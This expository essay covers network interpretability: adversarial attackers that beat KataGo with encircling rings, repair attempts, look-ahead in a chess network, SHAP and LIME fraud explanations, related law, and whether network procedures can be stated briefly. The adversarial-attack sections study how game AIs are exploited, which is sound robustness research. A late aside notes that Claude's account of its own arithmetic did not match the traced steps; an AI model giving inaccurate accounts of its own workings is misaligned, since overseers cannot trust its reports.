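KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

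In a typical game, the attacker makes a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that eventually link up in a ring, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In one game, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before the attacker played move 189, in ways that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

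A Go expert among the researchers learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move. Other people have since used the trick to beat several other programs. People can therefore understand and exploit the weakness, and it isn't limited to one sequence of moves or one network.

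Wang and colleagues also looked for the mistake in KataGo's activations. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was closed in one position and had a gap in the other. The change made almost no difference to the score, and none to the groups' liberties or the best next moves, but it greatly changed many KataGo networks' ratings. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed between the paired positions across the whole board, and no earlier layer had a comparable difference. The same channels stood out in three different pairs. They didn't stand out when the ring already had a gap and the researchers moved a stone that didn't matter.

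A later KataGo network, trained on examples of such rings, also differed from the older one mainly in these channels. The channels are clearly connected with the misjudgment, but it may begin earlier, because smaller differences between the two networks appeared several layers before them. The researchers compared activations without patching them, so they didn't show that the channels cause the misjudgment.

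### Counting around a loop

David Wu, KataGo's author, has proposed an explanation. He compares the network to a game of telephone because each convolution combines information only from nearby points. A natural way to count a group's liberties would be for each stone to pass each neighbor in the group a count of the liberties found in the other directions. The neighbor would add its own liberties and pass on the total.

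This works for a group that branches without forming a loop. Suppose a T-shaped group has one stone in the middle and others to its west, east and south. Enemy stones fill the two inner corners, so no liberty touches two of the group's stones.

| Stone | Liberties next to it |
|---|---|
| Middle | 1 |
| West | 2 |
| East | 2 |
| South | 1 |

The west, east and south stones send 2, 2 and 1 to the middle stone. Adding the middle stone's own liberty gives the correct total of 6. The middle stone sends 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 to the west stone, leaving out the 2 that came from there. Adding the west stone's own 2 liberties also gives 6. Each liberty reaches each stone by only one route, so it counts once in each stone's total.

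A ring of 20 stones might have only two liberties, on opposite sides. A report that travels clockwise collects both liberties on its first lap and returns to its start with a count of 2. The report doesn't record where those liberties were, so the second lap adds them again, for a count of 4. A network with 80 convolutional layers, like Leela Zero's, has enough steps for four laps. If every layer passed the report on, the count would reach 8, and reports traveling counterclockwise would add more. The group would then seem safe although the opponent could capture it in two moves.

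Counting correctly around loops would require the reports to carry more information, such as which stones they had already passed. Wu thinks training put little pressure on the network to learn this, because large loops around groups in real danger probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around an eye, are common and easy for a few layers to recognize directly.

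He was more than 70% confident that this is roughly what happens, or at least that the main causes are local convolutions and scarce data. His evidence is mostly behavioral. Breaking a ring usually corrected KataGo's rating, even if the enemy group inside was still surrounded. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were inside or outside. Three other programs he tested, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, misjudged the same kind of position. KataGo's ratings of such positions also changed quickly once it began training on a few of them, which fits the idea that they had been too rare in its earlier training.

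All this makes it very likely that the closed loop itself is the problem. It is weaker evidence that the network passes counts around the loop, because other faulty methods could also fail on loops. KataGo's hand-written code also gives the network liberty counts as inputs, so the network may be overcounting something else, such as eyes. If information about one eye went around the loop twice, the network would wrongly count two eyes and treat the group as completely safe. That would fit KataGo's extreme confidence in these positions.

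### Three repairs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a dangerous ring. Wu chose the positions by hand and added contrasting examples, such as the same group with a different number of liberties. After about five months of this training, the original attacker won only 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search and none in a test with search. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved network, and the attacker won 47% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

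Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued this contest with later KataGo networks and tried two more repairs. One was nine rounds of training in which the attacker and the defender took turns to improve. The other was to replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which uses attention to connect distant points in a single layer. In each case, they trained a new attacker against the repaired program:

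| Repaired program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and contents. The differences seemed minor to people, who could defend against one version about as easily as another. The program that had gone through nine rounds usually beat the attackers it had trained against, but the new attacker was trained to exploit it with only about a quarter of the computation used to train the program. The repairs helped somewhat. Another attacker, trained separately, beat that program in 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.

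The result with the vision transformer counts against part of Wu's explanation, because it makes it unlikely that local connections alone explain the failure. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suggest that self-play may be, because a program that only plays itself may never explore such positions. But the miscounting could still occur in both kinds of network, since a transformer can also learn to pass counts between neighboring stones, even though it doesn't have to.

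In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Whether a ring survives can depend on how many liberties each side has, which ones they share, the size of their eyes, a ko, or a third group nearby. He calls the result a "combinatorial explosion" and says the network still misjudges some combination of these factors when the ring is large enough.

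Wu also blames the rule of thumb for spotting false eyes, which fails on loops. An eye is usually false because the opponent can remove all other liberties from some of the stones around it, forcing the owner to fill the eye to save them. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group forms a loop through two eyes that both look false. The stones around each eye connect around the loop to the other eye, so they always have a second liberty and the group survives. People find this confusing at first, but Wu observes that they can usually apply the idea after a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

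### One wrong rule or many exceptions?

These failures could occur because the network follows a definite algorithm that is wrong for loops, or because it has a large collection of heuristics and none of them happens to cover loops.

The original KataGo network fits the first explanation fairly well. A single stone that closed the ring could change its rating, the same few channels responded in different positions, and programs trained by other people made the same mistake. If each program had learned a random collection of heuristics, they would be less likely to share that mistake. But programs that learn from similar games could also learn similar heuristics, so the shared mistake isn't decisive evidence.

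Other failures don't involve loops, so a mistake in counting around a loop doesn't explain them. Partway through training, Wang and colleagues' attacker was beating KataGo without search by trapping large groups with few liberties, most of which didn't form a loop. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers used a different trick to win 91% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo searching 512 positions per move. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating positions kept KataGo from recapturing.

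The original network could have used one fairly simple wrong method, rather than many heuristics, even though the repairs failed. Correcting that method should fix every ring at once, but training can instead lower the loss by adding exceptions for the rings in the new examples. The repaired networks would then use the same method for all other rings, with a growing list of exceptions.

A more direct test would be to look for Wu's reports in the activations. If his explanation is right, a count should keep rising as it travels around a ring from layer to layer. Replacing the report at one stone with the corresponding report from a broken ring should stop the rise and lower the network's rating of the group. The channels at layer 26 would be a reasonable place to check for a change in the rating, though the counting would probably happen in earlier layers.

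### Looking ahead without a search

Leela Zero seems to judge ladders by a shortcut, without simulating any moves. But there is evidence from a chess network that a single forward pass can also use future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines its network with a tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores on the square where a piece will land later.

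The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a smaller version didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, the activations on h4 should affect its choice even though White doesn't play there until its second move.

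To test this, Jenner and colleagues slightly changed each puzzle, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that affected the strong network's move but hardly affected the smaller network's, because these were likely to involve something harder than simple pattern recognition. They then patched activations from the changed puzzle into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

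In the tenth layer, patching the square of White's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the square of the first move and the one they had changed. These effects averaged only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

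They also found that one set of attention weights in the twelfth layer often carries some of this information from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. Setting a single one of its attention shares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other sets follow the moves of particular pieces, such as a knight's jumps. When the researchers stopped the sets for the piece that would make the second move from carrying information out of its destination square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Blocking the sets for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network computes some consequences of having that piece on that square.

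A simple probe predicted White's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy. A similar probe on an untrained network was right about 15% of the time, so the first probe's accuracy depended at least partly on what the network had learned in training. The patching results make it unlikely that the network stores this information without using it.

A network that had memorized common checkmating patterns might also treat h4 as important, without representing the moves in order. The experiments with piece movements make this less plausible, but they don't rule it out for every puzzle. The chosen puzzles are also unusual, because in 83% of them the opponent replies on the same square as White's first move, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other puzzles.

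Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the exact algorithm. They use "look-ahead" to mean considering future moves along a single line of play, and "search" to mean comparing several lines. Their experiments provide evidence of look-ahead but didn't test for search. The network was trained on the results of tree searches, so it may have learned to approximate them in a way that involves some future moves. This is much less than AlphaGo's programmed search does when it compares thousands of continuations.

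## Can the reasons for a fraud score be stated?

Fraud systems usually attach a short list to a score, showing the inputs that raised it most. Each item on the list is a reason code, which stands for a stock phrase such as "amount unusually high for this card". Producing this list takes much less work than a study like the one on the chess network, which a bank can't commission every time it blocks a card.

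A program produces the codes by estimating how much each input contributed to the score and printing the phrases for the largest contributions. For logistic regression, which is a single unit, the program can calculate each input's contribution to the total before the sigmoid exactly. The contribution is the input's weight times the difference between the input and its typical value. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the amount has a weight of 2 and a typical value of 1.5. A $1,000 payment adds 2 × (3 − 1.5) = 3 to the total. If a foreign shop adds 1.9 and the late hour adds 0.9, the codes are amount, country and hour, in that order.

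In a deep network, the effect of the transaction amount can depend on the country, the hour and every other input, so the score is not a simple sum of separate contributions. Someone has to choose a rule for dividing the score among the inputs, called an attribution method. The best known are LIME and SHAP.

### LIME and SHAP

Suppose a network gives a payment a score of 0.61, and only its amount and country are unusual. Replacing one or both with ordinary values produces these scores:

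| Unusual values kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 |
| Amount only | 0.05 |
| Country only | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.61 |

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It makes many altered copies of the payment, runs the network on each, and fits a weighted sum to the scores. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weights in the fitted sum are the explanation.

If all four rows counted equally, the best-fitting sum would assign 0.27 to the amount and 0.33 to the country. It would estimate the payment's own score as 0.495 instead of 0.61, and the ordinary payment's as −0.105, which is impossible for a probability. If LIME ignored the first row because it is least like the payment, the amount would get 0.50 and the country 0.56. The result therefore depends on the setting that determines how close a row must be to the payment to count.

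*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that LIME explains the simple substitute, which may not behave like the original model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested this on three credit datasets by using explanations as rules to predict the model's positive decisions. LIME's rules had false positive rates of 3% to 20%, while the other methods tested produced no false positives.

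Lundberg and Lee based SHAP (2017) on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payout among cooperating players. For a model with n features, the share of feature i is

shareᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of features without i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only those features keep their values. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Feature i's share is therefore the average amount by which adding it raises the score, taken over all orders of adding the features.

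Two features can come in only two orders. The amount raises the score by 0.04 (from 0.01 to 0.05) if it comes first and by 0.50 (from 0.11 to 0.61) if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.27. The country raises the score by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.56 if it comes second, so its share is 0.33. The shares add up to 0.60, the difference between this payment's score and the ordinary one's.

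### What the shares leave out

The amount alone adds only 0.04 to the score, and the country alone adds 0.10. Another 0.46 appears only when both are present, and the formula gives half of it to each, for totals of 0.27 and 0.33. A customer who sees only these totals might wrongly think that each feature was moderately suspicious on its own.

A different network could score the four rows 0.01, 0.28, 0.34 and 0.61. Its shares would also be 0.27 and 0.33, but each feature would add its full share whether or not the other was present. If the bank's threshold were 0.2, a large purchase from a domestic shop would pass under the first network and raise an alarm under the second. The customer couldn't work out from the shares which network the bank has.

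They reveal even less about the steps inside a network. Exact Shapley values depend only on a network's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same shares, whatever their hidden layers do. For XOR, suppose both inputs are on and the reference is both off. Each input raises the output by 1 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second, so its share is 0, even though switching off either input would change the output. The shares are the same for the network that counts its inputs and the one that compares them.

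In Marr's terms, an attribution is a partial summary of the top level for one payment. It lists influences on that payment's score, but nobody could use the list to compute the next payment's score. Even a very similar case may get a different list. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), people of the same or nearly the same age have SHAP values with opposite signs.

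### Suspicious compared with what?

The network needs a value for every input, so SHAP can't leave out a feature such as the country. Instead, it fills in each missing feature with values from a set of reference payments and averages the resulting scores. If the reference payments are genuine, the shares show what sets this payment apart from ordinary shopping. If they are past frauds, most of them large and foreign, replacing the amount or the country changes the score little, and other features rank higher.

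Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, tried both kinds of reference on IEEE-CIS, a public collection of card payments. They used 24 of its 433 features, mainly because the rest have no description a person could understand. When they changed the reference for one fraudulent payment, the top features changed noticeably for a neural network with three hidden layers, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. The results were more consistent for logistic regression, naive Bayes (a simple probability model) and a single decision tree. One payment is weak evidence for this ranking of models, but the formula itself implies that the reference matters, and they found no obvious reference to use for fraud.

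Collecting more data wouldn't settle the matter. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that different reference data define different Shapley values, so two answers can disagree even if neither is a bad estimate.

Programs also estimate SHAP values from samples, because an exact calculation with 24 features involves 2²³, or about 8.4 million, sets for each feature. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on the same models and inputs, drawing 100 new reference cases each time. For one loan refused by a transformer, the top three reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in the second. Such disagreements were common across their data on income, credit and diabetes, even for predictions made with high confidence. Summarizing the reference data into clusters made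 the runs agree better, but the explanations could then differ sharply from those based on all the data.

Speed also matters to a bank. On Psychoula and colleagues' server, SHAP took about 6 seconds to explain one of the neural network's scores with 600 reference payments, and 34 seconds with 4,000. LIME took about 4 seconds. Antom's system has to decide on a payment much faster, so explanations this slow would have to come after the decision.

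### Tests of faithfulness on fraud models

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Researchers often test this by changing the features the explanation ranks highest and checking how the model's output responds.

In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) compared SHAP explanations for several kinds of model on IEEE-CIS, a dataset of 590,540 payments. They ranked the features on 30 random samples of 200 payments and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.99 for XGBoost, which builds gradient-boosted trees, but only 0.51 for a transformer and 0.50 for an LSTM. A graph network, which connects payments that share a card or other details, scored 1.00, but its rankings were of 64 activations inside the network, which would mean nothing to an investigator.

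Uddin and Aziz then kept only the top five features and measured the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random fraud above a random genuine payment. The LSTM scored 0.49 and XGBoost 0.50, no better than guessing. By this measure XGBoost's top five were as inadequate as the LSTM's, though Uddin and Aziz treat the result as a weakness of the LSTM's explanations. Deleting the top 5, 10 and 15 features lowered XGBoost's AUC by 0.19, 0.26 and 0.29, as expected, but lowered the LSTM's by 0.55, 0.07 and 0.13. It would be odd for deleting five features to do far more harm than deleting ten, so the problem may lie partly in the test. Tests like this create payments unlike any the model has seen, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* warns that such tests have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness.

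Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, obtained clearer results with an isolation forest, which is a collection of random trees rather than a deep network. It treats a payment as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the others. Replacing the five features that an explanation ranked highest with typical values changed the score by about 4%, while replacing five random features changed it by 0.2%, so the explanations did pick out features that affected the score. However, the top five of the 376 features held only about 18% of the total importance that the explanation method assigned, so a list of five reasons would leave out most of it.

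Ozechi also checked whether old explanations still apply after a bank retrains its model. When he changed the features that the old explanations ranked highest, the new model's score moved about a quarter less than when he changed the features that fresh explanations ranked highest. The gap didn't widen over the four later periods he tested. A bank that keeps explanations on file should therefore record which version of the model they describe.

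Another way to test an explanation is to compare it with the crime itself. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) checked whether explanations of graph networks picked out the transfers that made up a known laundering pattern. The GNNExplainer method did better than the networks' attention shares, and both did better than random choice. In one illustrated case, GNNExplainer found two of the three relevant transfers within reach. Finding these transfers is useful to an investigator, but it is an imperfect test of faithfulness, since a network can flag the right transfer for another reason.

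### Do the reasons help fraud analysts?

An imperfect list of reasons might still help the people who review alarms. Two studies tested this with the same three professional analysts, who reviewed payments to a large online retailer. The retailer's model approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and the analysts review the uncertain ones.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, first showed the analysts 200 payments without the model's score, then another 200 with it. They then showed 300 payments for each of three explanation methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is specific to decision trees. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. Half the payments were fraudulent.

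In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues made the experiment more like the analysts' real work. They used 500 payments in each of seven conditions and kept the actual fraud rate of 15%. The analysts could approve a payment, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. To check whether the content of an explanation mattered, the researchers added one condition with randomly chosen features and another with irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

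They also changed the main measure from accuracy to the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of the revenue perfect decisions would have earned. A missed fraud cost three times the value of the payment. Declining a genuine payment cost less, because the customer might pay another way and would probably come back.

| What the analysts saw | Correct, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Correct, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 |
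|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| … and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| … and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| … and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| … and random features | – | – | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| … and irrelevant features | – | – | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 |

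In the first study, seeing the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, which makes the two studies look more contradictory than they are.

In the second study, the score again made the analysts faster, and this time more accurate too. Real explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy or revenue compared with the score alone, and they did no better than random or irrelevant features. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. Yet analysts reported being sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME and 24% with only the score, so asking people whether an explanation helped them is a poor way to measure whether it did.

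The 2022 times include ten minutes for every payment referred to a senior colleague. Analysts referred 5.9% of payments without the score and 2.2% with it, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The accuracy figures can also mislead, because 15% of the payments were fraudulent. Approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

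Both studies had only three analysts, who went through the conditions in a fixed order. In the second study, the first explanations they saw were from SHAP and the last were fake, so they may have learned to ignore explanations along the way. In interviews, one analyst described ignoring explanations that didn't make sense. The model being explained was a random forest, so neither study tested a deep network.

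I expect the main finding to carry over to a network that reads a table of named features, because the analysts would see the same kind of list. SHAP can calculate exact values for trees but usually has to approximate them for networks, so the lists would probably be no better. It is less clear whether the finding would hold for a network that reads a card's history, such as TREASURE, which can take in more than 8,000 values from a single card. An explanation could point to a particular earlier purchase, which might tell an analyst more than "amount" does, but these experiments didn't include explanations like that.

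The analysts wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with past decisions. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) had already proposed a program that shows an analyst similar past cases and whether each was really fraud. An earlier study by the same researchers had found that SHAP alone didn't improve decisions about alarms. Their program can treat two payments as similar if their SHAP explanations are alike, even if the payments themselves aren't. Analysts at a Dutch bank found it useful and easy to use, but the researchers measured its effect on decisions only with simulated users.

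### Would a readable model do as well?

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that banks and courts shouldn't need such explanations. She reasoned that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that always agreed with the model could replace it. She also disputed that readable models are less accurate. When the data are a well-prepared table of meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as complex ones.

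Her first argument applies best to explanations of a whole model. A statement about one payment, such as "the score would have been 0.05 from a domestic shop", can be true even though it couldn't replace the model. Her second argument is about accuracy, and Jesus and colleagues hold the opposite view, that simpler models are usually much less accurate. Uddin and Aziz's results on IEEE-CIS allow a comparison. The last column summarizes precision over all levels of recall, and higher is better.

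| Model | Precision | Recall | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 27.3% | 35.5% | 0.17 |
| Random forest | 55.7% | 33.8% | 0.42 |
| XGBoost | 60.9% | 39.5% | 0.47 |
| Transformer | 51.0% | 36.9% | 0.41 |
| LSTM | 60.4% | 41.2% | 0.47 |
| Graph network | 70.6% | 52.4% | 0.63 |

Logistic regression was clearly worse, with nearly three false alarms for every correct one. But it doesn't represent readable models well, because it can't give extra weight to a combination, such as a large amount and a foreign country, unless someone adds that combination as a feature. Explainable boosting machines can, and they are still fairly readable. They add up one curve for each feature and a small table for each of some pairs of features, so the combination of a large amount and a foreign country would have its own table entry. Uddin and Aziz mention these models but leave testing them to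 future work.

Psychoula and colleagues' results give Rudin more support. Using 24 features of the same data, they scored models on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A single decision tree scored 0.75, a neural network 0.62, and gradient-boosted trees 0.79. But a decision tree is readable only if it is small, and they don't report the size of theirs. The boosted trees certainly weren't readable, since there were 100 of them, each up to 12 levels deep, which allows as many as 409,600 endings.

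So on a table of features, a deep network isn't reliably better than trees, and a bank that chooses a deep network should have to show that it gains something by doing so. The best evidence for deep networks comes from raw payment histories, as in Antom's live test against boosted trees. Rudin's claim is about tables of meaningful features, so it doesn't cover these histories. A readable model could use them only through hand-made features, and it would miss any pattern those features leave out.

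Readable models also have a drawback specific to fraud detection, because a thief who knows the rules can keep purchases just within them. A bank might therefore use a readable model but keep it secret.

### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The European Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient.

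The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A fraud network's weights and forward pass would therefore not be enough, even though they describe the calculation completely. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For the payment above, that would mean giving the scores of 0.05 and 0.11, which show the combination that the SHAP shares hide. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

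The judgment was about credit, and it applies to a fraud score only if the decision meets two GDPR conditions: it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The retailer in the analyst studies declined 3.2% of payments automatically, which meets the first condition. Human review of a score doesn't always prevent the condition from being met, because the Court held in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, 2023) that producing a score can itself be the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The second condition is harder to judge. Losing access to an account is probably significant enough, but having to use another card to buy a phone may not be. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which national or EU law may authorize automated decisions, so these rules can cover fraud scoring.

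Annex III of the EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in that annex. This right therefore doesn't cover decisions based on a card-fraud model, though the GDPR may still apply.

In the United States, the main duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. A lender that takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan, must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The rule's definition of adverse action generally excludes refusing to authorize a transaction at the point of sale, so a bank that stops a suspicious card payment usually doesn't owe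 the customer reasons under this rule. It may owe them if it closes a credit card account or rejects an application because of a fraud score. Uddin and Aziz also cite US supervisory guidance on models, which covers how banks document and control their models and gives customers no right to reasons.

Where Regulation B does apply, lenders must give something close to reason codes. According to its official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and a lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how that counted against the person. The reasons must still be the ones that mattered in the lender's scoring. To select them, a lender may compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who barely passed. These two choices of reference data can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

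## Could a network's procedure be too long to state?

The European Court of Justice wants explanations that are concise and intelligible, but a network's procedure may have no description that is both concise and accurate. The network would still have an algorithm, because a finite list of definite steps is an algorithm however long it is. Whether anyone could read the list depends partly on the reader, who has limited time and memory and knows only certain notations.

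### Thirty-one thousand pages

Leela Zero, the Go network whose ladder reading researchers have partly traced, has 80 convolutional layers with 256 filters each. Every filter has 3 × 3 weights for each of 256 channels, which makes 589,824 weights per layer and about 47 million in all. At two bytes per weight and one printed character per byte, they would fill about 31,000 pages of 3,000 characters. Someone who read a page every two minutes, 40 hours a week, would need six months to finish. Antom's fraud model, with about 7 billion weights, would fill about 4.7 million pages.

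These figures are only upper limits on how much we would have to write down. A million digits of π would fill 333 pages and look random, but a program of a few lines can print them. Computer scientists define the description length of an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can calculate this length, so failing to shorten a description doesn't prove that it can't be shortened.

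### Short code, long weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. They and their students understand that code, but the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody they know can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. They hold that, at least so far, people have needed a compact description to understand anything in a meaningful sense.

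They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. They believe the useful rules for playing Go have a heavy tail, meaning that however many a player has learned, the remaining ones still contain a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to distill Go into instructional books, largely without success.

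One proposed explanation is that a network's procedure is long because most of the information in the network comes from the world, which is full of peculiarities. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. Nobody could derive these facts from a general principle, so a system that uses them has to store them. A fraud network may likewise have to store facts about thousands of individual merchants.

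Go doesn't fit this explanation well. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, so its weights came from the rules of Go, the training code and some random numbers. If a short program generated the random numbers, the code and the rules would in principle describe the weights completely and fairly briefly. The method of perfect play given earlier, which works backwards from finished games, is even shorter. But using the first description takes an enormous amount of computing, and nobody could ever finish using the second. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this by saying that people know no compact way to express the "instantaneous valuation" of a position. Their claim about Go must therefore be that no short description can be used to play well quickly.

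A short description can also be unreadable. According to Lillicrap and Kording, engineers can't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 numbers. At two bytes each, these would fill only 67 pages, but reading them without an explanation wouldn't help anyone understand the network.

People lack a vocabulary in which the numbers mean something. Lillicrap and Kording's test for such a vocabulary is whether programmers could use it to write a strong Go network without training one. Huybrechs met the equivalent test for sorting by building a sorting network by hand. The test seems too demanding as a general standard, since a cardiologist can understand a heart without being able to build one. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find a compact description of a trained network, and suggest that researchers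 might also look for a proof that none exists.

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already raised this difficulty in a thought experiment. If neuroscientists knew every connection in a network, the behavior of every neuron, the learning rule and the full training history, they would still have to decide what counts as understanding the network.

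### Skills that people can't put into words

People also have skills they can't explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but can't say how we do it.

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi explained how cyclists keep their balance. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, so the bicycle follows a series of gentle curves. For a given lean, the curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curve is a quarter as sharp. Few cyclists know this rule. Polanyi added that it wouldn't teach anyone to ride, because nobody could calculate the curve in time and the rule leaves out other things that matter.

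Polanyi's cyclist shows that someone can follow a regular procedure without being able to state it. A physicist could state this one in a sentence, so the example leaves open whether any skills lack a short description. It does show that a short description may be useless for performing the skill, which is a reason to doubt Lillicrap and Kording's test.

The comparison with networks has limits, because anyone who has a network's weights can record every step it takes, while we can't inspect a cyclist's brain in full. We can, however, ask the cyclist how they ride. A language model can answer a similar question, but Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the steps that researchers traced.

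We usually trust skilled people because we have watched them succeed. Trusting a network for the same reason is riskier, as KataGo's failure with rings of stones shows.

### Explaining a network by what shaped it

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, accept that a network's weights may have no short formula. They wouldn't expect one, because a long series of small improvements tends to produce something complicated. They propose explaining a network by its task, its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) and its learning rule. This explains why the network turned out as it did, much as biologists explain a fin by the demands of swimming.

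Their main example is V1, the first area of the cortex to process what we see. Many cells there respond to edges at particular angles, and a one-line formula, the Gabor filter, describes them fairly well. Anyone who knows the formula can work out what would happen if the cells for one angle were missing. In 1996, Olshausen and Field trained a small network to reproduce images using as little activation as possible, and it developed similar edge detectors without anyone building them in. An early layer of a deep network trained to name objects predicts the V1 cells more accurately than either the formula or the small network, but no short formula describes that layer. Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that models of the brain generally provide less understanding as their predictions become more accurate.

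Cao and Yamins also defend what they call the contravariance principle. Suppose task A is harder than task B in the sense that every network that solves A also solves B. Then A has no more solutions than B, and usually fewer, so two networks that solve A are more likely to work alike than two that solve B. They conclude that researchers should study hard, realistic tasks, because an easy task has many solutions that may have little in common. This is consistent with the finding that networks learn modular addition, an easy task, in several ways.

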